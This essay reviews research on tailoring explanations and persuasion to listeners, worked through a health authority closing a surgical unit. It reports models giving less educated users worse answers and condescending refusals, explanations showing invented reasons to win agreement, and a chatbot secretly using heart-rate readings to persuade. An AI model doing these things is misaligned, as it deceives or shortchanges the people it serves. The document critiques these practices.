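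That paper also cites several newer studies with similar results. In randomised experiments by Liu and colleagues, people who had briefly used AI for maths and reading gave up sooner and did worse once they had to work alone. Shen and Tamkin found that programmers with AI access learned less about an unfamiliar code library. Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils over 30 months and estimated that those who took up AI got higher homework marks and lower marks in closed-book exams, though this study was not randomised.

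Ordinary chatbots do not always have this effect. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than those without it on a test immediately afterwards, which they took without AI, and 0.21 higher a week later. Differences in how students used AI, recorded in their chat logs, may explain why the results of such experiments differ. Most of those who used AI asked it to explain things, and they kept their advantage. The few who mainly had it write for them handed in better essays that day, but when they wrote alone a week later, they did no better than students who had never had AI. Since students chose how to use the chatbot, those who delegated may already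 have been less interested in the topic.

People often misjudge their own performance when they have such help. *The generative paradox* (2026) cites two studies by Fernandes and colleagues, with 698 participants, in which AI made people more accurate at logical reasoning but they substantially overestimated how well they did. An explainer could easily overestimate its listener's understanding in the same way. While the patient has the authority's chatbot open, she can answer any question about the closure by asking it. A better check is whether she can explain the decision to her daughter that evening, or question it at a public meeting, without using her phone.

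### Explaining an AI system to different people

An explainer has little to adapt to if few differences between people affect how well they understand an explanation. Nimmo and colleagues examined whether age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits predicted scores on a test of understanding. Only age and openness to new ideas did, with older and more open people scoring lower. Scores fell by roughly half a point out of 15 with each extra decade of age. Together, age and personality accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. Experience with AI made no difference, but most participants had little of it, so the study provides little evidence about experts. Everyone received the same kind of explanation, so the study also did not test whether tailoring would have helped.

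People differ in which explanations they prefer. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, had nearly 700 people in the US rank six styles of explanation for an AI decision such as a refused loan or a medical diagnosis. Some styles listed every cause, while others gave one cause or compared the person with somebody else or with their own past. The rankings varied with the person and the kind of decision, and no style suited everyone. The study recorded preferences but did not test whether participants understood their favourite style any better.

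Bahel and colleagues did measure learning, in a study of a tutoring program that gives students hints about an algorithm and can explain, over several pages, why it gave each hint. Earlier research with the program had found that students low in conscientiousness learned more with these explanations, while highly conscientious students learned more without them. Students low in "need for cognition", meaning they dislike effortful thinking, tended to ignore the explanations. For students low in both traits, Bahel and colleagues had the program open the first page of the explanation automatically and encourage them to stay if they closed it within 27 seconds.

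The change seemed to work extremely well. Students closed 70% of the gap between their first test score and full marks, compared with 20% for similar students who had to click to see an explanation. The effect was 2.9 standard deviations, several times larger than that of human tutoring in VanLehn's review. But it came from comparing 20 students with 16, and an effect this large in so small a study would probably shrink if the study were repeated. The explanations were also the same for everybody. Since the study included no students high in the two traits, it cannot show whether the pop-up page suited these students in particular or would have helped anyone, although the earlier findings give some reason to expect a difference.

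*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a system simply gives people the explanations they like. Sixty people steered a simulated self-driving car through a city while an assistant recommended a turn at each junction. About 30% of the recommendations were wrong. Each came with an explanation in the form of a sentence, a highlighted picture or a decision tree, and a flawed explanation contained a clue that the advice was bad. One version of the assistant used the style that the user had said she liked. Another did so only when it predicted that she would choose correctly, and otherwise used the style that had best helped her avoid mistakes.

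Users gave the preference-based version more positive feedback as they drove, but they also accepted more of its wrong advice and took longer routes. If its designers had relied on that feedback alone, they would have picked the version that left people worse at spotting errors. The balanced version did not detectably beat an assistant that gave everyone plain sentences, the style that had done best in an earlier study of 30 people. Only about 15 people took part in each comparison, so a moderate advantage could have gone unnoticed, but the result gives no reason to prefer tailoring where a good generic explanation is available.

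Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff had reached a similar conclusion in 2012 when they studied recommendations of films and cameras. They asked people to rate an item after reading an explanation and again once they knew the item better, and called an explanation effective if the two ratings were close. Explanations that mentioned the features a user cared about were less effective than general ones, although they may have pleased users more.

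### When a simpler account hides an objection

Newcomers usually benefit when an explanation leaves things out. In *Tailoring Explanations Through Conversation*, Luo, Studer and Dastani describe such omissions exactly by modelling an explanation as a tree, with the claim at the root, starting assumptions at the tips of the branches, and a step of reasoning wherever branches join. A listener understands the explanation if she can justify every assumption and every step. If she says she does not understand, the explainer works out what she may be missing and tries a different tree. Luo and colleagues prove that she will eventually be able to justify the claim if the explainer knows at least one explanation she can understand.

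In these terms, simplifying an explanation means cutting off a branch and asking the listener to take its conclusion on trust. The full argument for the closure might be that fewer patients die at the larger hospital and the two hospitals treat equally sick patients, so the larger one is safer. The patient hears only that the larger hospital is safer. This is a step towards the full account if she can ask why and get the missing reasons.

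But the missing branch may contain the weakest part of the argument. For example, 5% of high-risk patients and 1% of low-risk patients might die at both hospitals. If half of the small unit's patients are high-risk, but only a quarter of the larger hospital's, the overall death rates are the authority's 3% and 2%. Both figures are correct, but the larger hospital is no safer for anyone. The nurse would think to ask about this. The patient could ask too if her letter said, "Fewer patients die at the larger hospital, but its patients may be healthier to begin with." She would need no more expertise to read that than to read a letter that left out the difference in patients.

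A simplified account should leave the listener able to raise the main objections an expert would raise, even if she cannot work out the details. It should also contain nothing that has to be withdrawn when more detail is added. "The larger hospital has fewer deaths" still holds once the listener learns that its patients are healthier, but "you will be safer there" has to be withdrawn. An account of any length can meet both conditions.

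An explanation that people find clear can still fail the first condition, as a loan refusal in the survey by Ahn and colleagues illustrates. In one version, the applicant learns that she would have got the loan with a job paying more than $40,000 a year. The complete version lists all the causes, including her credit history, savings, lack of a job, and being a single woman who rents. The first version is easier to follow and shows her what to change, but only the second gives her any reason to ask whether the bank held her sex against her.

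Adapting to the listener's answers can make matters worse, because the explainer may treat an objection as a gap in the listener's knowledge. In the model that Luo and colleagues use, a listener who cannot justify an assumption does not understand the explanation, whatever her reason. The nurse may reject the assumption about equally sick patients because she knows it is false, while the patient may never have thought about it. The explainer responds to both by looking for an explanation that avoids the assumption. The model also implies that anyone who understands an explanation knows its conclusion to be true, so it cannot represent a listener who understands an argument and rejects it. This matters little in their example, where a doctor explains why people should drink water, but it rules out the councillor who follows every step of the case for closure and still opposes it.

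Knowledge tracing has the same weakness when the answer key is open to dispute. If the nurse replies that the death rates do not show which hospital is safer, and the system marks this as wrong, its estimate of her understanding drops from 0.4 to 0.08. It then gives her an easier explanation, with less about the point she got right. A system could avoid this by asking separately whether a listener follows a step and whether she accepts it.

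### Poorer answers for less educated users

Language models have also given some users worse information, and the need for simplicity does not justify this. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B on multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography that varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. Because the task was only to pick the right option, a user's lower level of education was no reason to pick a different one.

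All three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users on questions about common misconceptions. On school science questions the pattern was weaker, and for GPT-4 the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Accuracy fell most for users who had little education and were not native English speakers. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with under 4% when it was given no user biography. In some refusals it told the user that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", although it answered the same questions correctly for other users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 44% of its refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking.

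They suggest that training may be part of the cause. Companies train models on people's ratings of answers, and raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe. A model could learn to tell less educated people what they expect to hear. But the biographies were caricatures, and few real users introduce themselves that way, so the experiment may exaggerate the effect.

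Newer models have since replaced all three, and the 2024 error rates may no longer apply. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) found a related gap in 34 models that anyone can download. They rewrote real requests for writing help as about 191,000 versions in more and less fluent English. The least fluent requests got lower-quality responses than the most fluent. The models also mirrored the user's vocabulary and rhetoric, though not their spelling mistakes. The study covered only writing tasks and fluency, so it cannot settle whether current models still get more facts wrong for people with less schooling.

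Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn that a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations could produce the same unequal treatment even if users don't describe themselves. The patient might then get a worse answer about the closure than the nurse did because of how the patient wrote to the chatbot months ago.

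## Adapting to what the listener values

Two people can know the same facts about the closure and still want different accounts of it, because they care about different things. The councillor values local community, and the authority's system could learn this from her speeches. Suppose again that the savings will keep a clinic open in her town, although the system never considered this. The system could use her values in three ways. It could tell her how the closure will affect the town, including the 50 minutes it adds to every round trip to the hospital. It could argue that someone who values community should accept the closure for the sake of the clinic. Or it could tell her that the authority closed the unit to save the clinic.

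Only the claim about why the authority acted is false. But the councillor might like that letter best, and she could not tell from reading it that the claim is false.

### Telling her what matters to her

Medical law makes some tailoring a duty. In the United Kingdom, this duty comes from *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, a Supreme Court case about a birth. The judges Kerr and Reed (2015) set it out in the main judgment.

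Nadine Montgomery, who has diabetes and is just over five feet tall, gave birth at a Scottish hospital in 1999. Diabetic mothers tend to have large babies, and they face a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders will be too wide to pass through the pelvis without medical help. This emergency, called shoulder dystocia, can injure the mother but rarely causes the baby lasting harm. The judgment in Montgomery's case puts the risk of nerve damage to the baby's arm at about 0.2% and the risk of cerebral palsy or death at under 0.1%. Montgomery's obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not mention shoulder dystocia to her. McLellan testified that if she mentioned it, every diabetic patient would ask for a caesarean section, which she thought was not in their interests. Montgomery's son got stuck, was deprived of oxygen during the 12 minutes it took to deliver him, and has cerebral palsy.

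McLellan knew which risk would change Montgomery's mind, and she left it out for that reason. She also decided against another scan because the earlier ones were making Montgomery anxious. Kerr and Reed concluded instead that McLellan had all the more reason to disclose the risk because she knew it was likely to affect Montgomery's decision.

The Scottish courts had sided with McLellan because other responsible doctors would have kept quiet too. Kerr and Reed rejected that standard. They reasoned that how often an operation goes wrong is a medical question, but whether the risk is worth running depends partly on what the patient values, and doctors have no special expertise in that. Lady Hale added in a separate opinion that McLellan's view of caesareans did not look like a purely medical judgement. The authority's system makes a similar judgement when it weighs 25 minutes of travel against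 one death in a hundred operations, and the councillor could easily mistake this judgement for a technical result.

Under the court's test, a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of any material risk and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or ought to know that this particular patient would. The clause about the particular patient comes from *Rogers v Whitaker*, an Australian case in which a woman lost the sight of one eye. She was already blind in the other, so the risk mattered far more to her than it would have to most people.

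Because of the word "or" in this test, what the doctor knows about the patient can add to what the doctor must disclose, but it cannot remove anything that a reasonable patient would want to hear. There are three exceptions. A patient may decline to discuss the risks, and a doctor may withhold information that would seriously harm the patient's health. A doctor also need not consult a patient who cannot make a decision, such as one who is unconscious and needs urgent treatment. Kerr and Reed warn doctors not to use the exception for harm to stop a patient from making a choice the doctors consider unwise.

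The test still works as a rule for choosing what to tell the councillor, even though she is not consenting to an operation and the authority does not need her permission to close a unit. She should get everything on the generic page, plus the facts that matter to her. For example, a relative who visits a patient every day of a five-day hospital stay will spend over four extra hours travelling. The councillor may also want to know whether the staff will leave the town and whether the clinic will stay open.

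A fact can matter to her whether it counts for or against the closure. A letter that mentioned the clinic but left out the four hours would fail the test, even though she cares about the clinic. The authority could check such a letter by asking whether the system would have included each fact if it had supported the other side, for example whether it would have mentioned the clinic if the clinic were closing too.

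The councillor does not have to know the right question to ask. Montgomery told McLellan more than once that she was worried about the baby's size, but the Scottish courts held that this did not oblige McLellan to explain the risks, because Montgomery had not asked about specific ones. Kerr and Reed held that expressions of concern also count. If the councillor writes "What will this do to the town?", the system should tell her about travel times even if she doesn't mention them.

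On this reasoning, an explainer's duties grow as it learns more about the listener. An authority that collects information about people's values to persuade them would also learn which drawbacks they would most want to hear about. Avoiding such knowledge would not fully free an explainer from these duties, because they also cover what it "ought to know", and it can always ask the listener what she cares about.

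The judges also considered the objection that doctors have no time for such conversations. They answered that the law has to make even hurried doctors pause for them, and that a doctor does not meet her duty by bombarding a patient with technical information. A chatbot isn't under this time pressure, so a health authority that uses one would have little excuse for sending everyone a long document instead.

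The judgment allows a doctor to make a recommendation. Once the patient knows the case for and against each option, the doctor should explain why she thinks one of them is medically better. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, adds in its guidance that she must not pressure the patient to accept. The authority could likewise argue for the closure after telling the councillor what the town will lose.

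### Arguing from her values

Arguing for the closure by starting from the councillor's attachment to her community is an example of moral reframing. Much of the research on it uses the moral foundations theory developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, which sorts moral intuitions into groups such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In the United States, liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives give the other three more weight than liberals do.

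In 2013 Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported that arguments for protecting the environment usually appealed to care by describing harm to nature. When people instead read a message that appealed to purity, with pictures of filthy air and contaminated water, the difference between liberals' and conservatives' attitudes to the environment largely disappeared. In a 2015 paper they found similar effects on other issues. Conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that gay couples are proud and patriotic Americans than after reading an argument about fairness. Liberals supported military spending more when the argument presented the armed forces as a route to equality for disadvantaged people.

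People rarely appeal to a listener's values of their own accord. When Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to write something that would persuade conservatives, only 9% appealed to conservative values, and only 8% of conservatives writing for liberals appealed to liberal values. Language models can do this with little prompting. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, a one-sentence instruction was enough to make ChatGPT write a political advertisement about climate change for people who value fairness, and a different instruction produced an advertisement for people who value loyalty.

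The technique does not always work. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which stressing different moral foundations shifted liberals' support for AI but not conservatives'. *The right message can shift support for universal basic income* (Dolan, 2026) describes a larger and more successful experiment, on attitudes to a regular payment to everybody. Among more than 2,000 Americans, arguments based on social equality and family tradition shifted attitudes across party lines. People's values affected their reactions more than their party did, so a system that guessed the councillor's values from her party could easily be wrong.

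A 2026 experiment in the journal *Scientific Reports* tested moral reframing by having a chatbot give people the same recommendation in words that either fitted their moral values or did not. According to *L’intelligenza artificiale ha imparato come convincerci*, an article on the blog of the Italian comedian and politician Beppe Grillo, people were more likely to accept the recommendation when the wording fitted their values, and were willing to pay more for the recommended service. The effect was strongest among people with firm political convictions. The article gives no sample size or effect sizes, so it supports only the direction of the result.

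People who read the matching version also felt that the system understood them, and this feeling made the recommendation more effective. People can easily mistake feeling understood for understanding the recommendation. The councillor might leave a conversation convinced that the system knows what she cares about, but unable to say why the unit closed.

Other evidence suggests that people who follow a chatbot's advice may not be weighing its arguments. *Justification optional* reports a preregistered experiment with 1,269 people, in which participants accepted a chatbot's advice about a moral dilemma no more readily when it came with reasons than without. The same was true when they believed the advice came from a human moral adviser. Moral reframing could therefore work partly by giving the impression that the speaker is on the listener's side. But the two experiments cannot settle this,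 because advice on a moral dilemma differs too much from a chatbot's recommendation of a paid service.

A persuader can reframe an argument without misstating any facts. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) makes this point about chatbots instructed to stress an ideology such as pacifism or economic conservatism. In its experiment, every chatbot gave accurate information, and only the moral framing differed. Fact-checking the letter to the councillor would not show whether its argument was fair to her.

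Moral reframing can also improve understanding. The councillor may have assumed that the closure could benefit only the authority's accounts. She would then learn from the argument about the clinic, even if she still opposed the closure, because it points out a consequence that she had missed and that matters by her own standards. The experiments mostly measured attitudes or acceptance, so they cannot show how often this happens.

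### Whether the speaker must believe the argument

Suppose nobody at the authority cares much about local institutions. The authority could still appeal to the councillor's attachment to them, but some philosophers would consider this dishonest.

John Rawls discussed appeals to a listener's values in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997). He held that when citizens and officials decide fundamental political questions, they owe one another reasons that everyone could reasonably accept. Such reasons draw on shared political values, such as equal basic rights, and do not depend on any one religion or philosophy. He also allowed what he called reasoning from conjecture, in which a speaker argues from what she believes to be the listener's own convictions, perhaps religious ones, and tries to show that they leave room for accepting a reasonable political order. Rawls required her to explain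 her intentions and say that she does not hold the premises herself.

Rawls had constitutions in mind, and a surgical unit is a much smaller matter, but the authority could adopt the same rule. Its letter might read: "We closed the unit mainly to save money, and we did not consider the effect on local institutions. You have argued for keeping services in the town. The savings will keep the clinic open, and you may think that counts in favour of the closure." The councillor would know that this argument appeals to her values and was not the authority's own reason for the closure.

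In *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (2012), the legal philosopher Micah Schwartzman defended conjecture against the charge that it is insincere or manipulative. He thinks a speaker can argue sincerely from premises she rejects if she discloses that she rejects them and believes that they support the conclusion. These conditions would rule out the clinic argument if the authority expected the clinic to close next year anyway.

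A speaker can meet both conditions and still appeal only to those of the listener's convictions that suit the argument. The councillor may also believe that elderly people should not have to travel far for treatment, and that a town should have a say in what happens to its hospital. A system with a record of all her speeches could search them for the one belief that favours the closure and build an argument on it. Admitting that the authority does not share that belief would not tell her about the search.

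A defender of conjecture can reply that the conclusion must follow from all the listener's convictions together. If the system knows that the councillor cares more about elderly patients than about the clinic, it cannot honestly claim that her values support the closure. This is a good reply, but it requires the system to judge how she would weigh her values against one another, which she can do better herself. The system could instead set out her convictions that favour the closure alongside those that count against it, and let her weigh them. The same requirement applies when the system tells her what matters to her, and there too it guards against one-sided selection.

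Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier give shared reasons a smaller role than Rawls does. In a 2009 paper they defend the convergence view, on which a law is justified to the public if each person has sufficient reason to accept it by her own standards, even if everyone's reasons are different. The nurse might accept the closure because of the death rates, a taxpayer because of the £2 million, and the councillor because of the clinic. Supporters consider this view fairer to religious citizens, whose deepest reasons Rawls would not count as shared.

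Jonathan Quong, a philosopher who defends shared reasons, objects that convergence conflicts with sincerity. An official who claims that a law is justified to someone ought to believe that her reasons really justify it, but he will often think her reasons are bad. Convergence theorists answer that he only has to see that her reasons make sense by her own standards.

That answer is more convincing for values than for facts. The official can honestly accept that community matters to the councillor without feeling the same way. But suppose the nurse supports the closure because she thinks the larger hospital is safer, and the official knows that its patients are simply healthier to begin with. Her reason makes sense given what she believes, but he would be exploiting her mistake if he relied on it.

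Convergence also limits an explainer's choice of reasons, because each person's reason has to be sufficient in light of everything else she values. If the councillor's values count against the closure overall, a well-chosen argument about the clinic does not justify the closure to her. The authority would have to appeal to something else, such as her acceptance of the process that gave it the power to decide.

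The convergence view also does not require separate private messages, because it concerns what reasons people have, not how those reasons are delivered. The authority could print the nurse's, the taxpayer's and the councillor's reasons on one page and mark which ones led to the decision. Anyone could then challenge any of the arguments, and the authority would lose the advantage that persuaders gain when listeners cannot compare what they heard.

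The authority can apply these conditions without settling the disputed question of whether an AI system can sincerely believe anything. Its staff can find out whether the clinic will stay open and whether local institutions were a factor in the decision, and they can decide whether to endorse the argument themselves.

### Giving her reasons that played no part

The letter claiming that the authority closed the unit to save the clinic goes further, because it gives the wrong reason for the closure. *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* (Yang, Kagawa and Baba, 2026) tested what happens when an AI system says its advice is based on criteria that the listener already uses.

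Their online experiment had 167 participants and included three prediction tasks: whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and whether someone would want to see a date again. Participants first made decisions without help, and the researchers used these to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each criterion. In the main phase, participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and then made a final decision.

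The AI's predictions were always the original ones. Only the criteria in the explanation changed, according to the formula

v(α) = α × v_user + (1 − α) × v_AI

where v_user lists the participant's weights and v_AI lists the AI's. At α = 0 the explanation shows the criteria that the AI actually used. At α = 1 it shows the participant's own criteria as if they were the AI's. Each participant made 50 decisions, ten at each of five values of α, and nobody knew about the adjustment until afterwards.

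The same formula applies to the closure. Suppose the system gave 80% of the weight to savings, 20% to death rates and none to the clinic, while the councillor would give 40% to death rates and 60% to the clinic.

| α | Savings | Death rates | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the true weights) | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 35% | 45% |
| 1 (her own weights) | 0% | 40% | 60% |

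Any α above zero adds the clinic to the explanation, although it had no influence on the decision. At 0.75 the clinic appears to be the main reason, and the savings, which decided the matter, come last. If the councillor believed this, she might raise money for the clinic from another source and expect the unit to reopen, but the authority would still keep it closed. She would agree with the decision more but understand it less, since she could no longer predict what would have changed it.

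In the income task, participants agreed with the AI significantly more often when α was 0.75 or higher than when they saw the true criteria. In the dating task, agreement rose at those levels too, and even a small adjustment of 0.25 increased it. In the reoffending task, agreement did not change significantly at any level, but participants reported more trust and satisfaction, most noticeably when α was 0.75 or higher.

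Better advice cannot explain the extra agreement, because the predictions stayed the same. The income result is especially striking because that question has a right answer, and giving an explanation in the participant's own terms did not make the AI more accurate. More agreement does not necessarily mean more mistakes. If the AI predicts incomes better than people do, some participants who were persuaded by a false explanation may have ended up with the right answer, but they would have had no good way to tell when to reject the AI's prediction.

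The reoffending result is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues suggest that participants remained cautious because the stakes were high. Another possibility is that the adjustment had an effect too small for the experiment to detect. Either way, higher ratings did not come with better decisions, which was also true in the driving simulation by Silva and colleagues. People who trust an assistant more may also check it less the next time, but the experiment did not follow participants long enough to test this.

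The adjustment also made participants more alike in how easily the AI influenced them. A generic explanation leaves some people unconvinced because it appeals to criteria they don't use. These sceptics are useful to everyone else because they are the most likely to ask questions. An explainer that appeals to each listener's own criteria could win over many of them too.

The participants made predictions about strangers, whereas the councillor is judging a decision that affects her own town, so she has more reason to check the claim about the clinic. She may also know enough to find it suspicious. A patient without access to the authority's papers is less able to check it.

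Explanations can persuade people without being tailored to them. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people labelled news articles with help from a GPT model that explained its labels. Participants went along with the explanations and became more confident even when the model's label differed from the reference label. Explanations that cited explicit evidence of bias in the article were the most persuasive.

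An explainer can take the listener's criteria into account without inventing anything. In *Selective Explanations* (2023), Lai, Zhang and colleagues had people judge whether reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI that highlighted the words behind its prediction. A selective version gave priority to the words the user was likely to consider relevant. It used the participants' own feedback in an experiment with 118 people, and the views of a panel of similar users in another with 161.

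These selective explanations reduced participants' reliance on the AI when it was wrong. Lai and colleagues caution that some of the benefits came from the chance to give feedback, which also meant more work for participants. But the contrast with the blended criteria makes sense. If an AI has based its prediction on irrelevant words, a selection limited to its real reasons will offer little support for the prediction, and the user may notice. Blending would add other reasons that she finds convincing.

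An explanation can mislead by leaving out reasons, even if the ones it gives are real. The councillor cares about death rates, which did carry 20% of the weight. A letter that mentioned only death rates would give a true reason but hide the main one. An honest letter would have to include the savings even though she dislikes them as a reason, for example by saying that they carried 80% of the weight.

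*EXAGREE* (2024) proposes a different way to reconcile an explanation with the listener's expectations. Several models can often make almost equally accurate predictions while relying on different features of the data. The method searches among these models for the one whose explanation best matches the listener's view of what matters. The explanation can then be faithful to the model it describes and still make sense to the listener.

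This could be a legitimate way to choose a model before making any decisions. If two models predict surgical deaths equally well but the public thinks only one uses sensible criteria, the authority has a good reason to use that one, and its explanations will be true. But if the authority has already used one model to close the unit, it cannot use another to explain the closure to the councillor. If it searched for a different model for each listener, everyone would get an accurate description of some model, but most of those models would have had nothing to do with the closure.

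After the experiment, Yang and colleagues told participants how they had adjusted the explanations and asked whether this was acceptable. In the reoffending task, 71.8% disagreed with the practice. Participants were more willing to accept it in the dating task, where no criterion is obviously the right one. A false account of why the AI recommended someone is still false, but people may think less is at stake in dating.

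Participants also wanted to be told about the adjustment. In the reoffending task, 95.2% said that disclosure was necessary and 64.7% that it should be mandatory. They broadly expected disclosure even in the tasks where they were more willing to accept the practice, so their acceptance doesn't give an explainer permission to adjust without telling them. The form of disclosure also matters, whether or not a warning makes people harder to sway. If a note in the councillor's letter said that the system had adapted the reasons to her priorities, she would know that the weights were wrong but not which ones. She would need to see the 80% weight on savings to challenge the closure.

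## Adapting to temperament, emotion and bias

The councillor would probably stand by the values recorded in her profile. The patient's profile might record that she worries easily, trusts doctors, and minds a loss more than she welcomes an equal gain. These traits affect how she takes in an explanation, though she may not know she has them and would not give any of them as a reason for closing a surgical unit.

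### How a system learns someone's temperament

The simplest way to learn someone's temperament is to ask. Psychologists usually describe personality with the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel distressed). Ten questions are enough for a rough score on all five. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial of personalised chatbots, used a much longer survey that also covered politics, moral values, life events and how much people enjoy mental effort. It took a median of 26 minutes. A language model then turned the scores into plain descriptions for a chatbot to use. High neuroticism, for example, became "often worries or feels stressed".

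A system can also infer traits from behaviour. In 2015 Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell found that a computer model using only the pages Facebook users had liked predicted their scores on a personality questionnaire better (a correlation of 0.56) than their Facebook friends did (0.49). But that correlation accounts for less than a third of the differences between people, so such a model often misjudges individuals. The authority's system might classify a calm patient as nervous, and she couldn't correct the mistake if she couldn't see her profile.

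Stored conversations supply more personal material. One of the chatbots in the DeepMind trial kept summaries of what people had told it, and was instructed to include details as specific as "has fond childhood memories of eating fondue". Watches, earbuds and headsets can add signals from the body, which change from minute to minute and are hard to control.

### Reading the body during a conversation

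*Sensed but Not Told* tested whether bodily signals help a chatbot to persuade. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset with a heart-rate sensor and cameras that measured their pupils. Each had four conversations with a chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions the participant had chosen. In two conversations, the chatbot received figures on how much the participant's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message. It was also told to guess the participant's state of mind, choose a tone to suit it, and not mention the readings. In the other two, it received neither the figures nor these instructions. Participants wore the same headset in all four conversations and learned about the readings only halfway through.

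Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the readings and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, participants' opinions moved towards the chatbot's in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings and 12 of 46 without them.

The chatbot may have managed this without any insight into people's emotions. The researchers always switched the readings and the instructions on together and never gave the chatbot false readings, so random numbers might have worked just as well. With both on, 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with both off, and participants may have found assertions more convincing than questions.

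After the first two conversations, an experimenter told participants that the chatbot would now read their heart rate and pupil size. The readings then made a difference of only 0.33 points to the persuasiveness ratings, but people's opinions moved about as much as before. Everyone heard this at the same point in the session, so the drop in ratings could also have come from tiredness or familiarity with the chatbot. Knowing about the readings did not help participants see how they influenced the conversation, and one "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

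### Five days with a personalised adviser

A profile does not always make a chatbot more influential. In the DeepMind trial, 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The chatbot had no information about one group, summaries of earlier conversations for another, and the description drawn from the survey for a third. The researchers told the chatbots with profiles to weave in personal details without revealing that they had them.

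Participants rated these chatbots as clearly more personalised. But they felt no closer to their chatbots than the first group did, and found them no more competent or useful. All three groups warmed to the chatbot over the five days, so most of the change came from repeated contact. At the end, the chatbot proposed unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. People with a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible uses than the others did.

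Some results did differ between the groups. On the first day, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice than people without personalisation, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations, though the gap later narrowed. The group whose chatbot used conversation summaries showed this reluctance before there was anything to summarise, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions to personalise may explain it. The rate at which this group revealed personal information also grew faster than in the group without personalisation, although they did not describe their conversations as more intimate. If that finding holds up, a chatbot's memory leads people to add to their own profiles without noticing.

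After five days in the trial, people whose chatbot had no profile or only a memory were less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice, while those whose chatbot used the survey were not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a large file of facts seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a friend.

None of these chatbots was promoting a conclusion, and their instructions barred them from inferring traits participants had not stated. The trial is therefore good evidence that a profile alone does little to make people dependent within a week. A health authority that wants people to accept a closure is in a different position, because it would gain from knowing who worries and who defers.

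### Careful and superficial thinking

In the 1980s the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo described two ways people respond to a persuasive message. In their theory, the elaboration likelihood model, "elaboration" means thinking an argument through. People who are motivated and able to do this judge a message by its arguments. Others rely more on cues, such as the speaker's expertise or the sheer number of arguments.

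In 1981 Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman told students that their university might introduce a demanding final exam. Some students heard that it could start the following year, and others that it would start in ten years, after they had left. The strength of the arguments mattered most to students who might have to sit the exam. The others responded more to whether the proposal came from a panel of experts or a class of schoolchildren.

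Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson objected in 1999 that there is only one kind of thinking here. They said that in experiments like this one, the arguments were long and the cues short, so people who made little effort got no further than the cues. If they are right, an explainer has even more control over what a listener takes in, because it decides which points are short and which come first.

The nurse is motivated and able to check the death rates. The patient is at least as motivated, since the operation is hers, but anxiety may make checking harder for her. In a 2016 review of 177 samples, Tim Moran found that anxious people did somewhat worse on tests of working memory, which people need to compare several figures at once. In 2001 Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner reported that fearful people made more pessimistic estimates of risk and preferred safer options.

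The patient may therefore defer to whoever signed the letter. That can be sensible when she cannot judge whether two groups of patients are equally sick and an honest expert can. But deferring does not protect her if the expert's name is there to make up for a weak argument.

### The same figures in different words

Wording can also sway people when they have all the figures. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues, including Amos Tversky, asked doctors, business students and patients with various chronic illnesses to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many people out of 100 would be alive at each stage, and others read how many would be dead.

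| Out of 100 people | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Radiation avoids the immediate risk of surgery, but fewer patients survive five years. In the best-known comparison from this experiment, 18% of those who read about survivors chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. Readers could have worked out either version from the other by subtracting from 100. The framing effect, in which describing the same facts in different words changes people's judgement, was no smaller among the doctors than among the patients.

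Tversky and Daniel Kahneman explained such results by arguing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and that losses weigh more. In 1992 they estimated how much a gain or loss of size x matters to a typical person:

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain, and v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss

On this estimate, a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. A later analysis of many such estimates put the average closer to 2. These estimates mostly come from gambles with money, so they are only a rough guide to how people weigh deaths.

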